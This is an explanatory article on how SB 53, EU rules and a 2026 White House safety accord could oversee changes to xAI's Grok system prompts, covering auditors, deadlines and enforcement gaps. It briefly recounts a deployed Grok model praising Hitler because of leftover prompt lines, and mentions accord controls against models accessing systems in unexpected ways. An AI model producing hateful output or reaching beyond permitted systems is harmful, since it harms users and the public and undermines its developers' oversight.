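California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a general disclosure law for large AI developers. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California applies it will matter well beyond the state. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, but it doesn't require them to publish system prompts.

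An ordinary prompt edit would probably not count as a substantial modification of the model, because the weights stay the same. But the act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is following its own framework, and xAI's framework lists system prompts among the company's safeguards. If xAI removed a prompt-based safeguard while telling the public that it was in place, the state's attorney general might have a case. Like xAI's framework, however, the act is about catastrophes, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and not about slanted answers.

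European rules address system prompts more directly. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which xAI signed in 2025, developers of the most powerful models agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including its system prompt. The regulator therefore receives the prompt even if the public does not. But developers have to revise the report when their assessment of serious risks no longer holds, not every time they edit the prompt, so a short-lived edit might never be reported.

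Because the reply bot works on X, it is also exposed to the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets the European Commission order a very large platform to give it access to its algorithms and explain them. Officials could in principle ask for the deployed prompt, the text that other programs add to it and the record of changes, and compare all three with what xAI publishes on GitHub. They would need a reason to look, and the act doesn't require a platform to announce each prompt change.

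### The White House accord

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, will soon have an outside auditor or evaluator if it follows the two-page accord that Musk signed on September 29, 2026, with President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

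The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
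| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

These are dates for starting work. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31.

The published accounts of the accord and its deadlines don't mention system prompts, so it isn't known whether the accord covers changes to them. The accounts describe controls on a model's capabilities and "alignment" (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends), and the main concerns are cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the aim of keeping models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected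 ways".

"Alignment" can reasonably be read broadly. Mascellino reports that the controls are to cover deployment as well as training, and xAI said that a few leftover lines in July 2025 were enough to make a deployed model praise Hitler. An auditor who examined the model but ignored its instructions would have missed the cause. A narrow reading is just as easy to defend, since the companies' stated concerns are hacking and weapons, and each company is to set its own minimum standards. SpaceX could therefore decide that its standards don't cover edits to Grok's prompt.

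Enforcement is also weak. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no mechanism for enforcing the commitments. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, but Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That omission matters for published prompts because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that presented an old file as its chatbot's current instructions might be doing so. The commission would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead people about something they cared about, which could be difficult when few of Grok's users have opened the repository.

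The auditor will report to the board committee. Under the accord, the committee is supposed to be independent, though Musk has enough votes at SpaceX to choose the directors. An auditor with full access could settle much of what outsiders have been unable to establish about Grok by comparing the log of every change to the live prompts since May 2025 with grok-prompts. The commitments the White House has announced do not include that comparison or a promise by SpaceX to publish the result.
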